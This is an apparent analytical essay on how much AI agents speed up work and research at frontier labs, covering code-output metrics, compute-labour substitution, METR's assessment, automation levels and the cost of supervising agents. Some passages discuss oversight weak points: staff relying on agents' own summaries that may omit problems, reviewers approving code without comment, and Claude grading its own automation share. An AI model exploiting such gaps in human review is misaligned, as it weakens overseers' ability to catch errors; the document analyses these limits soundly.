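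This is good evidence against the idea that most of the extra code was junk, but it doesn't show that the code was equally valuable. An unused tool can stay in the codebase for years because nobody has a reason to delete it. Engineers also chose which tasks to hand over, and in the 2025 interviews they said they gave Claude throwaway code and kept difficult design work for themselves. If they still did so in 2026, agents may have matched people on deletions partly because they had easier work. But throwaway code is also more likely to be deleted, which would make agents look worse.

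More code means more failures, even if the failure rate stays the same. If a team has to reverse 2% of its changes, going from 1,000 changes a month to 5,000 raises the number of reversals from 20 to 100, and people have to deal with each one.

### Figures from other companies

The best-known figures from other labs measure different things. Google's 75%, OpenAI's 80% and Meta's internal targets are all shares, so none of them shows how much more each engineer produces.

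*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, which covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, found a 24% gain in merged pull requests that lasted through all four months of the study. Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits is much larger, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's is an estimate of what one kind of tool added, while Anthropic's is the total change over a period in which the models, the staff and the company all changed. Commits are also easier to increase than merged pull requests, which need a reviewer's approval. Anthropic's engineers probably did gain more, since they had earlier access to stronger models and the company had built its way of working around them, but these figures can't show how much more.

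### Why the true uplift could be lower or higher

Anthropic has a commercial reason to report large gains. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered an earlier study by the company, pointed out that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, because this attracts users and investors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the October report and its framing for similar reasons, as the company was expected to list its shares within weeks. The report does include warnings that a sales document would leave out. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) picks out two of them, that more code may not bring higher quality or better business results and that engineers did not adopt the tools at random. But the company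 still decided what to measure and which results to publish.

The work that follows coding is a more important reason to expect a lower uplift. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less. With agents, code review caused the gap. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too. An engineer's output can therefore rise several times over while the team's finished work rises much less, because colleagues have to do some of the extra work.

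The uplift may also be higher. The eightfold figure is measured against 2024, when staff already used chatbots. If Claude was adding 20% to output then, an eightfold rise since 2024 is a 9.6-fold rise over working without it. Newcomers could also raise the estimate, the opposite of their effect above. If new engineers produce half as much as established ones, a workforce that is two thirds new would produce only two thirds as much per person as an established one, so it would need an uplift of 1.5 to keep output per employee steady. This correction is smaller if many of the staff in 2024 were also new.

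Counts of code also miss some of what AI contributes. A researcher who drops a bad idea a week sooner because an agent helped analyze an experiment may merge no code. An engineer who uses an agent to find a simpler design may merge fewer lines than before. The March poll leaves out useful work that people would never have attempted without AI, such as some of the extra experiments.

The errors that inflate these figures seem larger than those that understate them. Counting lines or commits can overstate the gain several times over, while the 2024 baseline hides perhaps a fifth of it. For Anthropic's technical staff in the first half of 2026, an uplift between 1.5 and 4 times seems most plausible. Staff reported the lower figure in 2025, when they had far weaker models, and the upper figure is an estimate that Anthropic considers somewhat too high. Technical workers in METR's survey typically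 reported at most doubling the value of their work, which suggests the lower half of that range is more likely.

A lab could narrow the range without asking anyone to give up AI by releasing each new model to a random half of its teams a few weeks early and comparing how much finished work the two halves produced. The test would measure only the new model's improvement over the previous one, and a few weeks is too short for most research projects. But because early access would be random, the lab would not have to guess why some engineers adopted a tool before others.

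## From faster staff to faster AI research

If AI makes a lab's staff 2.5 times as productive, the lab's research will probably speed up by less than that, because research also needs computing power, which agents use rather than supply. The staff's productivity gain is also smaller than the speedup in coding, because they spend part of their time on other work. Simple formulas give rough estimates of both differences.

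### Amdahl's law

Suppose coding takes up a share p of a project and AI makes it s times faster. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, coding now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, and its result depends heavily on how much of the project is coding:

| Coding's share of the project | Speedup if coding is 8 times faster | Speedup if coding takes no time |
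|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |

A project that used to take 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, now takes 65. The other work still takes 60 days, so even instant coding would save only five more.

Once coding is fast, a lab gains more from having AI take over other steps than from speeding up coding further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, separates the two kinds of progress. More efficient AI does more work with the same computing power, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the project that is 80% coding, doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speedup from 3.3 to 4, while having them take over half of the remaining work at their present speed would raise it to 4.7.

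Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but people reorganize projects to do more of whatever has become faster. Consider a ten-day project with four days of coding and six of other work, including four days of deciding which of three designs to build. If agents make coding eight times faster, the project takes 6.5 days, which is 1.5 times faster than before. But the team could instead build all three designs and spend a day comparing them. Agents would do the 12 days' worth of coding in 1.5 days, and the other work would fall to three days. The project would then take 4.5 days, which is 2.2 times faster than before.

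At the old speeds, the reorganized project would have taken 15 days, 12 of them coding, so p has risen from 40% to 80%. Amdahl's law now gives a speedup of 3.3, but that is relative to a 15-day project that nobody would have attempted without AI. The speedup over what the team actually used to do is still 2.2.

Anthropic's staff must have changed their mix of work in some such way, or else they write more lines for the same result. If they used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needed the same proportion of code, their code output could at most have doubled, however fast the agents were. It rose eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates uplift from this figure with the formula

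U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that staff spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. It is far below 8 because extra code is worth less and less when the other work doesn't increase with it.

The uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If it is a poor substitute, agents must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce so much code, and staff now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it is a good substitute, agents need only have made coding about 5 times faster, but staff now spend 83% of their time on it. In both cases, the uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91.

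Padding matters more, because in METR's first trial developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5, which counts only AI's help with coding, and notes that others at METR disagree.

### Experiment compute

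Faster staff still need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but does require compute, and that its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

A lab with a fixed cluster can still get something out of extra labour. Staff can check code more carefully so that fewer runs fail, design smaller tests, or pick the best 100 of 300 ideas instead of testing the first 100 they think of. How much this helps depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

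F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the lab's effective research effort, K is its experiment compute, L is its research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

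Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). At 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table gives the effect of adding labour without adding compute, when both have equal weight:

| σ | Research effort with 4 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
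| 2.58 | 2.3 times as much | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as much | almost 2 times as much |
| 0 | no change | no change |

For σ = 0.5, this is the same as Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, so no amount of labour can more than double the research.

The 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and is a first estimate of σ for frontier labs, with a standard error of 0.34. The paper uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs used far more of it per employee. The estimate is so high because labs would respond this way if compute could easily replace labour.

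But frontier models also grew, so a test near full size needed more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces the amount of compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. This version put σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply that labour can replace compute rather easily or not at all, depending on the version.

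Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. That implies that every lab could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and if that number never changes, the data can show little about how labs trade off experiments against staff. The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and the data end before agents did much of the work.

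Which version is right depends on how much a lab can learn from small tests. Hugging Face's team made most of its choices with a model a third the size of the final one, which suggests that labs don't need a full-sized run for every idea. But Sholto Douglas has remarked that changes that help small models sometimes hurt large ones, which suggests that labs still need some large tests. The true σ probably lies between the two estimates, a range that includes both substitutes and complements.

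### What one more researcher is worth

The value of σ also affects how much a lab gains from hiring. Suppose AI gives every researcher an uplift of 4 while compute stays the same. A new hire then brings four times as much labour as before, but each unit of labour is worth less, because the lab has more of it and no more compute to use it on. With equal weights again, and with the value before AI set to 1:

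| σ | One more unit of labour | One more researcher with an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column also shows how much the lab gains by adding an agent that does as much work as one unaided researcher, before subtracting the computing power used to run the agent.

If σ is 1 or more, AI augments the researchers, and the lab would want more of them at the same salary. If σ is 0.5, a new researcher adds about a third less than before, despite being four times as productive, and the lab would want fewer.

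This changes if the lab also has four times as much compute. A new researcher would then be worth four times as much as before AI in every row except the last, where labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, so it could keep pace with a rising uplift for some time, although larger frontier models would use up part of the increase. Buying more processors may therefore raise the value of a lab's researchers as much as improving its agents does.

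The formula treats all labour as alike, but some researchers reduce the compute a lab needs. If one person's choice of experiments lets a lab learn as much from 50 runs as it used to learn from 100, that person has in effect doubled the lab's compute. Such people become more valuable as compute gets scarcer, while people who mainly write code become less valuable.

### Estimates of the overall speedup

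Kwa converts the gain in staff speed into a gain in research speed using a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's assessment of the 90% forecast. The rule multiplies the gain in labour, raised to the power 0.55, by the gain in compute, raised to the power 0.45. If compute is unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its speed. The rule is the CES formula with σ = 1, so it assumes a value for σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

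Researchers can also measure how fast the models are improving, but it is harder to tell why, because progress can speed up a great deal without AI doing the research. Their main tool is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when staff at the labs still mostly used chatbots and code completion. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as others on a combination of three measures, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

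Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, the company described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace and concentrated in engineering. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of its August report, the company described a large speedup of less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be above 2.

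The closest look by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

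METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

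*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which is important evidence about experiment compute. But outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

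The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's guess to estimate a speedup due to AI of 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Raising METR's 1.3 and 3 to the same power gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4.

| Date (2026) | Source | Method | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Unpublished | Well short of 2 |
| July | Kwa | Code output and an economic model | About 1.8 |
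| August | Anthropic | Internal estimate | Just below 2 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues, from METR | Benchmark trends, internal data and a guess at AI's share | About 1.7 |

The July and November figures are similar, which is mildly reassuring because one starts from what staff put in and the other mostly from how good the models are. But both are very uncertain, and they have different baselines. Kwa compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's baseline is a period when AI was already helping a little. The November figure also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

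In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. That possibility now seems to have come true. AI may have made Anthropic's research nearly twice as fast, though the company says its newest model is not close to being able to replace its research staff.

These estimates count against the view that labour is useless without more compute, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish between the other cases. With equal weights and unchanged compute, an uplift of 2.5 would make research 1.7 times as fast if σ is 2.58, 1.6 times if it is 1 and 1.4 times if it is 0.5. All three are well within METR's range. The cases would differ far more if labour increased a hundredfold, as it might if agents could do a researcher's whole job. No lab has yet reached that point, so forecasters have to guess which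 case applies.

### The debate of November 2026

Two of them, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and AI Futures Project forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed their guesses in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode released on November 27. Erdil said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data. In this scenario, AI keeps finding ways to use them more efficiently, and the loop continues until a lab gets something like ten years of progress in six months.

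Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, because the evidence is too thin to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that a lab will fully automate AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In his view, progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people need, will soon disappear.

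According to Whitfill and Wu, a loop of this kind has two main requirements. Labour has to be able to substitute for compute, or the loop will very probably run short of experiments and stall. Research effort also has to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. They cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, which found the second condition possible but the evidence for it mixed. A twofold speedup at one company doesn't show that either condition holds over the many further doublings Kokotajlo expects, so Erdil's caution seems reasonable. But METR didn't find a bottleneck, which is evidence against an early stall, and Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that even Erdil's odds are high enough to justify a serious plan.

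Both sides have moved their forecasts earlier. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, Patel's podcast had described him as thinking human-level AI was three decades away. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in his group, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of the group's forecasters expected one in 2027.

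Lifland and colleagues define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than only the world's best human researchers. A lab that passed it would no longer depend on people, but might still have a use for them, since a real lab could have both.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Erdil doubts that the acceleration compounds.

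In November, Patel wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's assessment and the growing use of agents at OpenAI. Among researchers there, the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, though that figure measures an input to research rather than its speed.

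His main argument came from mathematics. In about two years, AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, while showing little sign of being able to ask profound questions of its own. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while labs mostly want to know which methods train a better model, so they can make a lot of progress by persistently trying combinations of known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. Douglas had told him that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, and many had already seen the value of attention, one of its main parts.

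Patel is probably right that much of AI research consists of trying combinations of known ideas. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a lab has to train a model to find out whether a combination works, and may have to train a large one to be sure. The analogy with mathematics is therefore strongest if small tests reliably predict what works in large models. If they don't, agents could propose thousands of good combinations and a lab would still have to wait for processors to test them on.

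Some readers objected from experience, including one who told Patel that he must not be using AI every day in a real job, because people who did weren't seeing anything like what he described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he had himself argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He added that it would be totally wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

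## Delegation and the cost of supervising agents

How much time agents save depends on how much of a task staff can delegate and how long they spend giving instructions and checking the result. For example, an engineer can delegate an entire bug fix, or only the search for the faulty line.

### Six levels of automation

Anthropic measures these degrees on the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI wrote for its list of research tasks, and calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

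| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally looks something up, suggests ideas or polishes text | Works as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
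| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether sparse attention makes a small model less accurate. At AL2, the researcher writes the code and asks AI about the error messages. At AL3, an agent writes the attention code and the scoring script, but the researcher decides what to test and assembles the experiment. At AL4, the researcher asks for the test, and the agent designs it, runs it and writes up the result. The researcher notices that the agent compared models of different sizes, sends the work back, and approves the second version. At AL5, the agent would catch that mistake itself, and the lab could rely on the result without anyone reading it first.

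The step from AL3 to AL4 changes a researcher's day the most, because the researcher no longer has to stay with the task throughout. At AL4, the researcher works mainly at the start and end of a task, so one person can run several agents at once.

### How Anthropic rated its own work

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes how the company built it:

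1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, using records from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 nodes, which are task categories at different levels of detail. The 378 most detailed categories cover about 40 sampled tasks each, on average.
3. Claude researched how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a grader, assigned the automation levels.

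In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work (AL4). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, and none was at AL5. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, according to IT之家, and 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. By either figure, most of the increase took about half a year.

The index is more informative than the share of code written by AI, because it covers work other than coding and accounts for what people still do. But Claude rated its own contribution, and the grader probably shares some of the blind spots of the model that did the research. The records may also favour AI, because an agent leaves a full transcript of its work, while a researcher may reject two bad designs in a conversation and then type a one-line request for the third, which makes the task look like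 AL4 in the records. Anthropic also has two reasons to welcome a high figure, since it sells Claude, and its chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which fast automation would help to justify. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would be an easy way to test the grader.

The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a lab's staff spend 20 hours a week on each of two kinds of task. If agents start to lead one kind, and people then need only 2 hours a week to supervise it, AI leads half of the work by number of tasks. But that kind accounts for only 2 of the 22 hours people now spend, so AI leads only 9% of the work when tasks are weighted by human hours. An index weighted by current human hours would therefore rise slowly even if automation was fast, because each task would lose most of its weight once agents took it over.

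A jump from 1% to 26% can also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If a quarter of the tasks moved up from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, the average level would rise by only 0.25. Many tasks may have been close to AL4 in the spring, in which case a modest improvement in the models would have been enough to move them up.

Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor the figures. METR's assessment of the company is consistent with the absence of work at AL5. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

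### OpenAI's figures and the 2025 survey

OpenAI used a different measure in the figures it published eleven days before Anthropic's. In mid-August, agents in its research organization, including those started by other agents, worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

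These figures show how much researchers use agents, but not how much of any task they hand over. In *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, Popular AI (2026) warns against reading the ratio as a threefold speedup, because it measures how long agents run, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as many hours as one that spends the night finding a better training method.

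OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to AL4. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

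The intern is not very reliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the main results of a follow-up that OpenAI published on November 18. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model for users). An agent that can do some tasks lasting several days may therefore still fail at many that take an afternoon. How much a researcher can safely delegate depends on the kind of task as much as on its length.

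Anthropic asked its staff about delegation more directly in an August 2025 survey, and more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. This result and the 26% in the index don't form a single trend of slightly rising delegation, because the index put the share of work led by Claude below 1% six months after the survey, when the models were already better. Either most of those respondents were near the bottom of the range, or they meant something looser by full delegation than the grader meant by AL4. If they meant work that nobody checks, the right comparison is with AL5, and the index recorded no work at that level.

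### When delegation saves time

Whether it is worth delegating a task depends on four quantities. Let h be the hours a person would need to do the task alone, s the hours needed to specify it for an agent, r the hours needed to review the result, and q the probability that the result is good enough to use. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The expected time with delegation is then

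s + r + (1 − q)h

This is less than h when

s + r < qh

In words, specifying and reviewing have to take less time than the agent can be expected to save.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks had risen from 26% to 76%. As a hypothetical example of what such a rise could mean, suppose a person needs 8 hours to do a task, half an hour to specify it for Claude, and an hour and a half to review the result.

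| Success rate (q) | Expected hours with delegation | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 7.92 | 0.08 (about 5 minutes) |
| 76% | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

Delegating a task breaks even at a success rate of 25%. At 26% it saves almost no time, while at 76% it saves half a day. The time saved grows about fiftyfold when the success rate roughly triples, because at 26% supervision takes up nearly all the time that delegating would otherwise save. This may be part of the reason Anthropic's index rose so fast. Once a model passes the break-even point for a kind of task, staff suddenly have a good reason to delegate all tasks of that kind.

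The same formula applies to OpenAI's results. For a three-hour research task with a 46% success rate, specifying and reviewing have to take less than 83 minutes in total. For a coding task of the same length with a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes, which isn't long to understand a complex change to an inference system.

A person can also send a failed task back to the agent. If every attempt has the same probability q of success and requires time s for new instructions and r for review, the expected time is (s + r)/q. In the example, with a success rate of 76%, this is 2.6 hours, compared with 3.9 hours if the person takes over after one failure. The break-even condition is the same in both cases. In practice, a second attempt is often less likely to succeed than the first, because whatever caused the first failure is still there.

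Better instructions can also be worth the time. In the original example, spending an extra half hour on the specification saves time on average if it raises the success rate by more than 6.25 percentage points, which is half an hour divided by eight hours.

The formula's weakest assumption is that review catches every failure. If the reviewer misses a quarter of them, and each missed failure later takes 40 hours to trace and repair, the expected time at a 76% success rate rises from 3.92 hours to 5.84, and the saving falls by almost half. Missed failures are a particular danger in code for training models, where mistakes often produce no error message. A lab can therefore lose time by cutting review even if most of its agents' work is good.

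Supervision also limits how much faster a person can work. Even with a perfect agent, the person in the example spends two hours on each task, so they can finish at most four times as many as before. Beyond that point, a better model helps only if it needs fewer instructions or its work is easier to check.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own workforce (Wilmers and colleagues, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*) shows how much agent work employees now supervise. In August, interactive agents, which employees direct in a session, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This count excludes agents that run entirely on their own. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1.

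The date when agents' hours first exceeded people's depends on which agents are counted. 华尔街见闻 puts it in March 2026, counting interactive and autonomous agents together. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, puts it in May, possibly the month when interactive agents alone passed human hours.

The ratio for Anthropic's research organization is about six times OpenAI's 3.1, but the two companies count differently, so Anthropic's researchers don't necessarily delegate six times as much. At a ratio of 6 to 1, employees who did nothing but supervise could spend 10 minutes on each hour of an agent's work, and at 19 to 1, about 3 minutes. The real figures must be lower, since staff also have other work.

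Agents consequently spend most of their time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that this waiting took up about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. At that rate, an agent would work for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session. Doubling its speed would save 10 minutes, while halving people's response time would save 40.

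The waiting may not cost Anthropic much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle engineer still draws a salary, but an idle agent uses almost no computing power. If the total includes nights, an agent that finishes in the evening and waits until morning adds many hours of waiting, even though nobody was too busy to answer it. The 80% figure is good evidence that faster agents alone would not speed up these sessions much, but weaker evidence that the company is short of supervisors.

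The volume of text is a more serious problem. Even outside the technical departments, reading everything an employee's agents write in a week would take half the employee's working week. In engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks. According to Hochstein, the estimate starts from the average amount of text an agent produces per session.

Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, which typically includes many intermediate steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a bug is gone can look at the final change and the test results. But staff have to choose what to read, often based on the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out a problem, they may never look at the part of the output that shows it.

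Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They build tools that show what their agents are doing, and monitor chains of agents that pass work to one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22% within about a year. This is not the same as 22% of employees' time, as some accounts describe it. People also work without Claude, and if the share is based on the number of sessions, a short session about monitoring counts as much as a long one about something else.

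The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown and hired more people for nontechnical jobs. But even technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings. As agents take over the coding, more of the remaining work is deciding what to do and agreeing on it with colleagues.

Hochstein connects this with cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety research in the early 1980s. A central idea of the field is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and that some of the new work is unlike anything they did before. Supervising agents is an example of the reinstatement effect, but it also takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to free. A lab is augmenting its staff if it needs more supervisors because agents are so productive, but if it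 needs them because agents make so many mistakes, it is just paying more for each finished task.

### Code review under a mandate to double output

Two studies from outside the frontier labs show what happens to review when the amount of code rises quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the company's AI tool logs. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

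It came close to its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the increase grew with experience, reaching about 50% under the study's strictest controls. The method resembles the comparison of Anthropic's engineers and has the same weakness, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

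The added requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was concentrated in newer code, barely appeared in old repositories, and didn't differ detectably between junior and senior developers.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

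The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. This is encouraging, since lighter human review might have let more faults through. But these rates only include problems that someone noticed, and people who read less code notice fewer problems. The measures also don't capture what reviewers used to learn from reading their colleagues' work. An approval without comment adds to the number of merged pull requests whether the code was good, an automated reviewer had already dealt with its faults, or the reviewer had no time.

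This company may resemble a frontier lab more than most companies do, because it set no limits on how much AI its developers could use. The researchers consider their results an upper bound for the industry. But a frontier lab has stronger models and more code to review, so its reviewers are probably under at least as much pressure.

### Review at vLLM and SGLang

The other study, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, covers 33,228 pull requests merged into vLLM and SGLang up to June 2026. Both are open-source programs for running language models efficiently, and their code is close to what infrastructure and inference engineers write at frontier labs.

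| Measure | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests a month, earliest period | 38 | 42 |
| Merged pull requests a month, January 2025 to June 2026 | 797 | 743 |
| Comments per pull request, early | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Comments per pull request, January 2025 to June 2026 | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Median days from opening to merging, January 2025 to June 2026 | 1.04 | 0.62 |

Comments on vLLM pull requests appear to have risen from about 33 a month to almost 2,900. The typical pull request stayed small, so the extra discussion isn't due to larger changes. Bots account for an estimated 15% to 20% of the increase in comments per pull request. Most changes still merge within a day or so, but a tenth take more than two weeks.

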